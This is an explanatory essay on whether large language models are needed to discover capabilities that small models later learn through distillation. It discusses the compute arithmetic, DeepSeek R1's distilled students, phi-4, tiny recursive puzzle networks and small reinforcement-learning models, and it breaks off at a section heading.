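# Are large AI models needed to discover capabilities but not to run them?

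## What the claim says, and how large models train small ones

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters and run in data centres. Small ones have a few billion and can run on a laptop, and many learned much of what they do from large ones.

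In the best-known case, from 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to build R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In this method, the model attempts problems and is rewarded whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. DeepSeek then used R1's outputs to further train existing models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these small models beat the ones DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

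Cases like this have led some people to claim that only a large model can produce a capability for the first time, but a small model can then learn it from the large model's outputs and run it with little compute. On this view, scale matters for discovering capabilities but not for using them.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a version of this claim in July 2024, in a post that Simon Willison reproduced, when he wrote that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". Whether he was right matters to regulators because several laws and proposals impose duties based on how much computation was used to train a model.

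### What a model costs to train and to run

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. In a model of the ordinary dense design, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training must also work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. Hence two rules of thumb:

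training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token the model reads or writes

A model with 400 billion parameters therefore uses about 800 billion FLOP per token, and a model with 8 billion uses about 16 billion. The large model uses 50 times as much compute per token, and this recurring expense is the commercial reason for small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that running a model over its lifetime typically costs far more than training it.

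Multiplying R1's 671 billion parameters by two greatly overstates the compute needed to run it, because R1 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the parameters.

### How a teacher trains a student

The teacher is the model that supplies the outputs, and the student is the model that learns from them. Strictly, distillation means training the student to match the teacher's full output, including its probabilities. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes this technical meaning from the looser one now in use. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the looser meaning, which covers any training of one model on another's outputs. The looser meaning is the useful one here, and it includes four methods that differ in what the teacher provides.

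Start with matching probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss, the number that training tries to make small, as

loss = − Σₐ q(a) · log p(a)

The sum runs over all tokens *a* in the vocabulary, where q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree. Ordinary training has no teacher, so q is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. The formula then reduces to −log p(next token), which treats all wrong tokens alike.

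A teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information that the correct answer alone lacks. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier applied to a picture of a BMW. The classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects what it has learned about how things resemble each other.

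Such small numbers hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divide the model's raw scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the raw scores z for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 2 and −4 (invented figures). At T = 1, the truck's probability is about 3 in 10,000 and the carrot's is less than one in a million. At T = 5, the truck gets 16% and the carrot 5%, and a student can learn from the difference between them.

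Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone and 74 when trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. This comparison somewhat favours the teacher, because the small network had no protection against overfitting when it trained alone, and ordinary remedies for overfitting might have produced some of the gain. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised a single setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the new value by looking at test performance, which somewhat inflates the figure. What the student knew about 3s had come from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

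The same method works on language models, with some extra bookkeeping. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) ran its whole training text through a teacher with 8 billion parameters. The teacher produced about 131,000 scores for each token, and the paper kept the 256 highest probabilities, which could be reused to train several students. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in the simplest version, a vocabulary shared by teacher and student. Companies that sell a model's answers over the internet usually return only the text, without the probabilities.

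The next method requires only the teacher's text. The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. In the formula above, q becomes 1 for whichever token the teacher wrote. This discards the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens, and Song and Zheng cite work in which students closely copied a teacher's style but were less competent.

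It is easy to do, though, and the datasets have grown quickly. According to the RLHF Book, Stanford's Alpaca of 2023 had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 of 2025 had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The number of prompts grew 23-fold, and the average text per prompt grew even more, from roughly 200 tokens to over 8,000.

The extra length is mostly reasoning. In OpenThoughts and similar collections, examples include the teacher's reasoning trace (the intermediate steps it wrote before its final answer), and the student learns to produce both the trace and the answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the loss as −Σ log p(answer, trace | question), summed over the examples. Developers often cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

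How much traces help a student depends on its size and the task. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and then off, so that only the format of the training data differed. Traces were the best use of a compute budget only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. In other cases, it was better to use the compute another way, such as on a larger model trained on plain answers. Traces are also 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, and a student that has learned to write them needs compute for the extra tokens whenever it runs. If an 8-billion-parameter student writes 20 times as many tokens as a 400-billion-parameter model that answers directly, its 50-fold compute advantage per token shrinks to 2.5-fold per answer.

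All the methods so far share a weakness when the teacher's text is fixed in advance. The student learns to continue text written by the teacher or another author, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Small errors can compound. According to the older theory that Song and Zheng draw on, the total error in the worst case grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a serious problem for a trace of several thousand tokens.

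On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student write while the teacher scores each token. A common version uses the score log(q/p), where q is the probability the teacher gave the student's chosen token and p is the probability the student gave it. Training makes the token more likely in that context if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older approach to watching a chess grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach, and the new one to having someone grade each of the novice's own moves. The feedback is much denser than in reinforcement learning, where a whole attempt may receive a single score. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same laboratory reproduced the on-policy recipe behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a fraction of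 the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed.

The teacher doesn't have to be a bigger model, either. Song and Zheng describe a variant in which a copy of the student scores the original. The copy's advantage is that it has seen the worked solution, which the original has not.

### The idea before language models

The claim about discovery is older than today's language models. In the mid-2000s, the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models voting together, far too large to run on a handheld device or a hearing aid. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) used the ensemble to label new data and trained one compact model on the labels. Some of the resulting networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. Caruana, quoted in FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge*, said that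 the models that do the learning can be different from the models that deliver what was learned.

Hinton and colleagues later made the same point with an analogy to insects. A larva's body is suited to feeding and an adult's to travel and reproduction, and they argued that the model used in training likewise need not be the one deployed. They distilled ten speech-recognition models into one model the same size as each of the ten, and it kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

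The clearest early statement of the claim came in 2014 from Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* They worked with shallow networks, which have a single main layer of processing. On a standard speech test, a shallow network with about 180 million parameters had an error rate of 23.6% when trained on the original data. A network of the same size and nearly the same design had an error rate of 20.0% when trained to mimic an ensemble of deep networks, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network. A shallow network could evidently represent the better solution, but the training methods of the time could not find it from the data without training a complex model first. In a footnote, however, Ba and Caruana took their result as a sign that better learning algorithms should make that step unnecessary.

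The students in this work were shallower than their teachers but not smaller, and the best of them had about 14 times as many parameters as the convolutional network it nearly equalled. The work therefore doesn't show that small networks can match large ones, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The result also didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), on which Caruana also worked, found that students there needed several convolutional layers of their own, even with a very accurate teacher.

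### Four claims in one

"Scale for discovery, not for use" bundles together four statements:

1. A small model can hold the capability.
2. The small models that have it today did in fact depend on larger ones.
3. No small model could have got there another way at a feasible cost.
4. Oversight should therefore attach to discovery.

A single small model that has a capability shows that the capability fits into that number of parameters, though other capabilities may not. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models that the French company Mistral made from a teacher with 24 billion parameters. The smallest, with 3 billion, scores 60.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with the teacher's 55.8. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, it scores 59.2 compared with the teacher's 79.3.

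A small model depended on a larger one if the larger model's outputs were used to train it. Sometimes it can inherit more than outputs. Mistral's student models were trained to match their teacher's token probabilities, but they also started as cut-down copies of the teacher's parameters. Past dependence doesn't show that a teacher was necessary, because developers may have used one only because it was the cheapest of several options.

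The claim therefore depends mostly on the third statement, which is also the hardest to test because it concerns models that nobody built. DeepSeek's failure to get equally good small models by reinforcement learning alone supports it, but this was one company, with the methods and budget it had at the time. What counts as "feasible" also depends on the budget, since a large firm may easily afford what a university cannot.

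The statement about oversight would not follow even if the other three were true. If discovering a capability takes an enormous training run and copying it takes a few hundred thousand samples, one could argue that regulators should watch the enormous runs, because they are few and conspicuous, or that they should watch the copying, because that is how the capability reaches everyone else. But if small developers can develop the capability unaided, watching the big runs misses them.

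The word "scale" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the size of a model or the total compute spent on it. Models of very different sizes can use the same amount of training compute. Under the training formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and so does a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model gets nearly 1,900. Developers accept that inefficiency, which Busbridge and colleagues call overtraining, because the resulting model takes little compute to run.

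Total compute also depends on whether one includes the teacher's compute. Mistral trained its students on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with the 36 trillion it cites for Qwen3. For a 14-billion-parameter model, that is at most 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁴. But running the 24-billion-parameter teacher over 3 trillion tokens to get its probabilities adds another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the teacher took further compute.

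So discovering a capability might require a lot of compute but not a large model. A developer could use the compute for a very long training run of a small model, or for millions of attempts at problems with checkable answers. Then Karpathy's claim that models must get larger first would be wrong, but a rule that counts training FLOP could still catch the discovery if it counted all of them.

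## The view that a large model has to come first

People who hold this view argue that web pages mix reasoning with facts, and that a model trained to predict the pages has to learn both. A page that works through a chemistry problem, for example, demonstrates reasoning but is also full of formulas, names and constants. Karpathy called the two "entangled" in the July 2024 post that Willison reproduced. He compared ordinary training to a closed-book exam in which the candidate sees the first few words of an arbitrary web page and must recite the rest. Models do surprisingly well at this, and can even recite the SHA hashes of common numbers, which are strings of apparently random characters that a standard formula produces. But memorising this much takes a great many parameters, even though knowing things like hashes doesn't help a model reason.

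Karpathy proposes rewriting the training data so that it teaches reasoning while containing fewer facts. There is far too much text for people to rewrite, so a model has to do it, and that model must be good enough to understand the material. The first such model has only the raw web to learn from, so it has to be large. It then helps to write the data for its successor, which does the same for the next model, in what Karpathy called a "staircase of improvement".

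He thought the staircase could end with very small models. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2024), he guessed that most people would consider GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, "smart" if it had the right parameter values. He conceded that it might lose some marks on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because it wouldn't remember all of its chemistry. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* adds that a smart enough model could look such facts up.

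Karpathy restated the argument in October 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a random document from a leading laboratory's training data is "total garbage", and that developers build very big models to compress all that data, mostly by memorising it. He estimated that a "cognitive core", a model that reasons well but looks most facts up, would have about a billion parameters. Patel asked why it shouldn't have tens of millions, given how fast models had been shrinking. Karpathy replied that a model needs some knowledge of its own, because it can't reason internally if it has to look everything up.

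Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A model that learns from raw web text must be large before it reasons well, because it has to memorise so much else.
2. Reasoning on its own fits into far fewer parameters.
3. Developers can replace much of the raw text with text that teaches reasoning more directly.
4. Only a model that already reasons well can write enough of that text at a feasible cost.

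If all four claims are true, the first model to reason well has to be large and later ones can be small. All four are empirical, and Karpathy offered them as a bet, without experiments. Distilled models give some support to the idea that reasoning needs few parameters. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion parameters and solves 28.9% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, solves 9.3%. However, the small model does worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and on one programming test, though it does better on another programming test.

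The premises about raw web text and about what can write its replacement are easier to challenge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and a way to check the answers, not rewritten text. DeepSeek directly tested whether a small model could learn to reason well this way. If it could, it wouldn't need a large one first.

### DeepSeek's comparison

The test, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, took one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, programming and science. At each step the model received 32 questions and made 16 attempts at each, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The training then scored every attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

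advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek ran it for more than 10,000 steps, or over 5 million attempts.

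The other copy learned from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned it for two or three passes over about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek had that model answer each question several times, kept only correct answers and threw out traces that were hard to read or mixed languages. The remaining 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the training data for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without R1's reasoning training.

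The distilled copy did better on every test (scores in %):

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, single answers | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 40.2 | 57.2 |

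The gap is widest on AIME and programming. On MATH-500, both models are near the maximum score. The reinforcement learning run doesn't look botched, since the resulting model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME.

DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, whereas small models that rely on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous compute and may still perform worse than distilled ones. It also concluded that distillation is economical, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Together, these conclusions come close to Karpathy's position, though DeepSeek hedged both with "may".

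DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive during training, but no more accurate. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. The largest went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME in 10,400 steps. The 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% with nearly the same method and a similar number of steps. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and it advised other researchers to use large models.

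However, the same report contains a partial counterexample. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The result, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba released the base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1 became the first reasoning model, so its training data can't have included output from reasoning models.

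So reinforcement learning can substantially improve a 7-billion-parameter model, at least in mathematics, if earlier training has prepared it. This makes the failures at 7 and 16 billion parameters harder to interpret, because the models that failed differed from those that worked in training data and design as well as size, and any of these may have mattered. Still, 22.3% is far below the 55.5% that DeepSeek got by distilling R1 into a later 7-billion-parameter model from the same line of mathematics models.

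### How far the comparison reaches

The 32-billion-parameter experiment used one training recipe and one family of base models, and its two copies also benefited from different amounts of training. R1's training began with several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected outputs. The distilled copy inherited the results of this whole sequence, while the other copy went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The 25-point gap on AIME therefore reflects the combined effect of the teacher and the longer sequence. A fairer test would compare the distilled copy with a 32-billion-parameter model that had gone through R1's whole sequence, including fine-tuning on its own best answers.

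Distillation also took far more compute in total, if the teacher's training is counted. The 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens, so two or three passes over them took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual training formula. For the other copy, generating the attempts and training on them would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP if every attempt had run to the full 32,768 tokens, and the true figure is probably much lower. Distillation alone therefore looks as if it took less compute, or at worst a comparable amount. But the teacher started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 60 times the most that the other copy's training can have used. R1's reinforcement learning and data creation took another 147,000 GPU-hours.

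How to count that compute depends on the question. A developer who can download R1 doesn't have to spend any compute on training it, and DeepSeek could divide the training compute among the six students and everyone who uses R1 directly. But the claim at issue is that no small model could have reached the same capabilities first, and testing it would require training a small model with the teacher's whole compute budget. DeepSeek's experiment shows that using a teacher saves a lot of compute once the teacher exists. The scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues helps to settle whether a teacher makes the small model possible or only reduces the compute needed to train it.

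R1 has far more parameters than its 32-billion-parameter student, but the two do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion FLOP, while the student takes about 64 billion. If R1's scale was the reason it could learn what the smaller model couldn't, storage probably mattered more than arithmetic. That would fit with theoretical reasons for thinking that finding a solution takes a bigger network than holding it.

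### A student that passes its teacher

Microsoft's phi models, which are small and learn largely from synthetic text, are the closest thing to a test of Karpathy's proposal to rewrite the data. The earlier ones mostly distilled the capabilities of GPT-4, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). For phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the researchers used GPT-4o as the teacher and produced about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in 50 broad types.

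They selected passages from web pages, books and code for their educational value, and had language models turn these into exercises, discussions and worked problems, rather than simply asking GPT-4o to write textbooks. A model then criticised and revised the drafts. For some of the programming material, they took existing code and generated the instruction that it would answer. They used this text in the main training run as well as the later stages.

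Abdin and colleagues explain why rewritten text should be easier to learn from. A person who writes up a mathematics problem may put the answer first, having worked it out elsewhere, so a model that learns from the page must predict the answer before it has seen any of the steps. A language model writes each token based on the ones before it, so its solutions come in an order that another model can follow. Karpathy's objection to web text was slightly different, since he objected to the facts mixed in with the reasoning rather than to reasoning that is out of order or missing.

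There is also evidence for his version. Graphcore Research's *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a summary by outside researchers, highlights trials in which Microsoft varied the mixture of training data. A 13-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic text scored 4.9 points higher on MATH than phi-3-medium, the previous model of about the same size, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. With rewritten web pages added, the gain on MATH rose to 8.1 points and the loss on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7. So it seems possible to improve reasoning while knowledge falls, as the argument requires. The final phi-4 mixture kept a good deal of ordinary web text, and the loss on TriviaQA was only about a point.

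Phi-4 attracted the most attention for beating its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests, including GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and MATH (80.4% to 74.6%). GPT-4o scored higher on most others, such as HumanEval, a programming test (90.6% to 82.6%), and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions (39.4% to 3.0%).

Abdin and colleagues take the wins as evidence that their methods "go beyond distillation". Graphcore Research found this less convincing, because GPQA and MATH are narrow tests of question answering, which phi-4 was trained on heavily. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because phi-4 also did better than GPT-4o on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its data.

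One way a student can outperform the teacher whose answers it learned from is to train on filtered answers. For many questions, the researchers generated several independent answers and kept the most common one. They dropped questions on which all the answers agreed, as too easy, and those on which the answers varied widely. If a teacher gets a question right 60% of the time (an invented figure), the majority of 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time, even if all the wrong attempts agree with each other. A student trained on the majority answers therefore learns from better answers than its teacher usually gives. The researchers also checked synthetic code by running it, and they found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

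If discovery means that a large model must reach a given level of performance before a small one can copy it, phi-4 is a counterexample on GPQA and MATH, at least relative to its own teacher. But phi-4 is consistent with Karpathy's version of the claim, in which the large model is needed to prepare the data, because GPT-4o did that. One could also argue that GPT-4o already had the ability but showed it unreliably, and that voting brought it out. I think that's partly right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any gain by a student could then be attributed to an ability the teacher already had.

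Phi-4 later became a teacher itself. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes using it to write mathematical dialogues in seven formats, including a debate and an interview. To translate questions and answers into fifteen languages, NVIDIA used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion per token. Neither teacher is large by the standards of 2025. Once a large model has generated the first training data, small models can prepare data for other models, although phi-4's own data still leads back to GPT-4o.

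An online post about the model Phi-4 argued that anyone without access to a leading model of 2024 would have a hard time training the next one. A commenter objected that an open-source model could supply the training data, which might get a developer close enough to the frontier for many purposes. The author agreed that the wording had been too strong, and instead argued that progress would depend less on collecting web text and more on paying to run a good model at length, which could be an open one.

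### Which small models have a documented teacher

Developers acknowledge using teacher models to train several of the best-known small models. Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), which cites the company's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean. Toner adds that the major AI companies routinely distil their own most advanced models. Google also used distillation for some of its open-weight models, including the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and all sizes of Gemma 3.

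Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of two bigger ones, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training when Meta announced both models in April 2025. Maverick is much smaller than Behemoth but still large, with 400 billion parameters.

Small models are still learning from larger ones in 2026, though the documented teachers aren't always very large. Mistral's Ministral 3 models learned from a teacher with 24 billion parameters, and the small Apertus models from one with 8 billion. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a collection of 191 billion tokens of synthetic text for models small enough to run on personal devices. A reasoning model acts as the teacher, and both the students' failures and their successes become new teaching material. So "large first" often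 means only "larger than the student", and some people would call a teacher of 8 or 24 billion parameters small.

For many other models, the existence of a teacher is only an inference. Karpathy told Patel that any small model is "almost certainly distilled", but he was judging from how well distillation works and cited no records. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives another reason why models have shrunk, which is that developers overtrain small models to save on running costs. Overtraining needs no teacher. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained with much more compute than Llama 2 70B, which is the same size.

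The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* recounts that when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned out to be unusually good, people speculated that it had learned from synthetic data written by a larger, unreleased model, Opus 3.5. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied this, writing that Sonnet's training had not involved a larger or more expensive model in any way. Outsiders can't check his claim, and a company may prefer not to disclose that it trained one model on another's output. But if he was right, one of the best models of its time had no larger teacher, so strong performance from a mid-sized model is poor evidence that it learned from a larger one.

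Outsiders also sometimes report a teacher model that the student's developer has not acknowledged. Toner describes a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used over 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, apparently for distillation. She considers the evidence of such distillation strong, but says it is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress and that it is probably not the main factor.

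A model can learn from another model by accident. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. R1 was built on V3-Base, so even the standard example of a large model discovering a capability for itself may have had some teaching. So may any small model described as having no teacher, if its developer collected web text after chatbots became common.

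## The view that small models can do without a large teacher

Developers often use a large teacher because it saves compute, so a small model that had one may not have needed it. Evidence that large teachers are unnecessary therefore has to come from small models that had no teacher, or whose teacher was no bigger than they were.

### Tiny networks that learn puzzles from scratch

The clearest exceptions are networks that solve puzzles but can't use language. An ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a hidden rule changes it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, and it requires no specialised knowledge.

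In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built a 7-million-parameter network for such puzzles, about a hundred-thousandth the size of R1. The network, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has only two layers, which it uses repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and separate working notes, both stored as lists of numbers. It revises the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft using the notes, and repeats the cycle. During training, it receives corrections to its draft up to 16 times per puzzle. Reusing its layers gives it much of the depth of a large network without the extra parameters.

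TRM had no teacher and no earlier training on text. It learned from the public ARC-AGI puzzles and 160 similar ones, each recoloured, rotated or shifted in a thousand ways. Training took about three days on four H100 chips. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared its scores with those of the large models of the time (in %, with two attempts allowed):

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRM | 44.6 | 7.8 |
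| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4, thinking mode | 66.7 | 16.0 |

After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and reshuffled copies of them, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. R1 solved none. With a larger, four-layer network and about the same compute, accuracy fell to 79.5%, apparently because the larger network memorised its few examples.

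Even smaller networks can learn to solve some puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameter values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

Grok 4 was already well ahead of TRM, and large models have since extended their lead. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, or 54% with extra software that makes it check and revise its answers. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, raised the small-network scores to only 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. But large models' higher scores don't affect the question here, which is whether a small network can learn a skill without a larger model.

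It matters how general the skill is. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined TRM's predecessor, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and found that it trains on example pairs from the same puzzles it is later tested on. The answers to the test grids stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, and the model scored 32% on puzzles its developers had never seen. But when ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the model's score on the public test fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its performance came from training on each test puzzle's own examples, and only a little from skills carried over from other puzzles.

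When it answers, the model also sees only the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the example pairs. It must have learned during training what that number stands for. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published copy of TRM and found the same dependence on the number. The model scored 40% with the correct numbers and zero with blank or random ones. Of those 40 points, 10.75 came from running the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote.

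A tiny network such as TRM can learn a new rule from a handful of examples, which refutes any claim that *all* capabilities need a large model first. But TRM has to be trained on every new puzzle. People usually care whether the claim holds for models that can take on an unfamiliar problem stated in ordinary language, which TRM can't do.

### Reinforcement learning on small language models

DeepSeek's attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, and its run at 32 billion produced much worse results than distillation. Other developers have since done much better with small models, which suggests that DeepSeek's training recipe or base models partly explain its poor results.

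The Chinese company Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B from scratch in 2025 and tried reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without first fine-tuning it on anyone's reasoning traces. Xiaomi reports that this version scored 56.4% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run had reached 47.0% with a model more than four times as large, and its distilled 7-billion-parameter model had reached 55.5%. Fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning helped further, and the version of MiMo trained that way scored 68.2%, according to the comparison in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

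Xu and colleagues, who work at the social-media company Weibo, trained an even smaller model, VibeThinker-1.5B. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba mathematics model that scored 6.7% on AIME 2024. After about 3,900 GPU-hours of training, which cost $7,800, the model scored 80.3%, just above the original R1's 79.8%. On AIME 2025 it scored 74.4%, compared with R1's 70.0%. Alibaba had released the base model in September 2024, so it can't have memorised the 2025 questions, and the Weibo team removed examples from the later training data that shared ten consecutive words with the tests.

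Its reinforcement learning concentrates on problems that the model solves about half the time. Each problem's contribution is multiplied by

weight = exp(−λ · D), where D = p · log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/0.5)

Here p is the share of the model's attempts that are correct, and λ controls how strongly training favours problems the model solves about half the time. At p = 0.5, D is zero and the weight is 1. With λ = 2 (an invented value), a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.48. DeepSeek's method already ignored problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and this one also gives less weight to problems close to either extreme. A small model, which fails more often, has more to gain from well-chosen problems.

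But before the reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, in a stage they call "Diversity-Exploring Distillation". They saved copies of the model during this training, picked the copies that most often found a correct answer when given many tries, and averaged those copies' parameters. They wanted the model to have many different ways of approaching a problem, so that reinforcement learning could select among them. Most of the training data came from public datasets and some was the team's own synthetic data, but they don't name the models that wrote the solutions.

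Their successor model more clearly relied on teachers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, used unnamed "strong teacher models" to write several reasoning traces for each question. Where a new question had no known answer, they used the answer the teachers gave most often. The model has 3 billion parameters and scores 94.3% on AIME 2026, level with the 94.2% of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. It also passed 123 of 128 attempts at programming-contest problems from April and May 2026. On GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge, it scores 70.2%, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek V3.2.

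The VibeThinker models are therefore good evidence that a small model can reason well about mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether it needs a teacher to learn how. Distillation and reinforcement learning both contributed, and the published scores don't show how much each added.

### What the base model had already read

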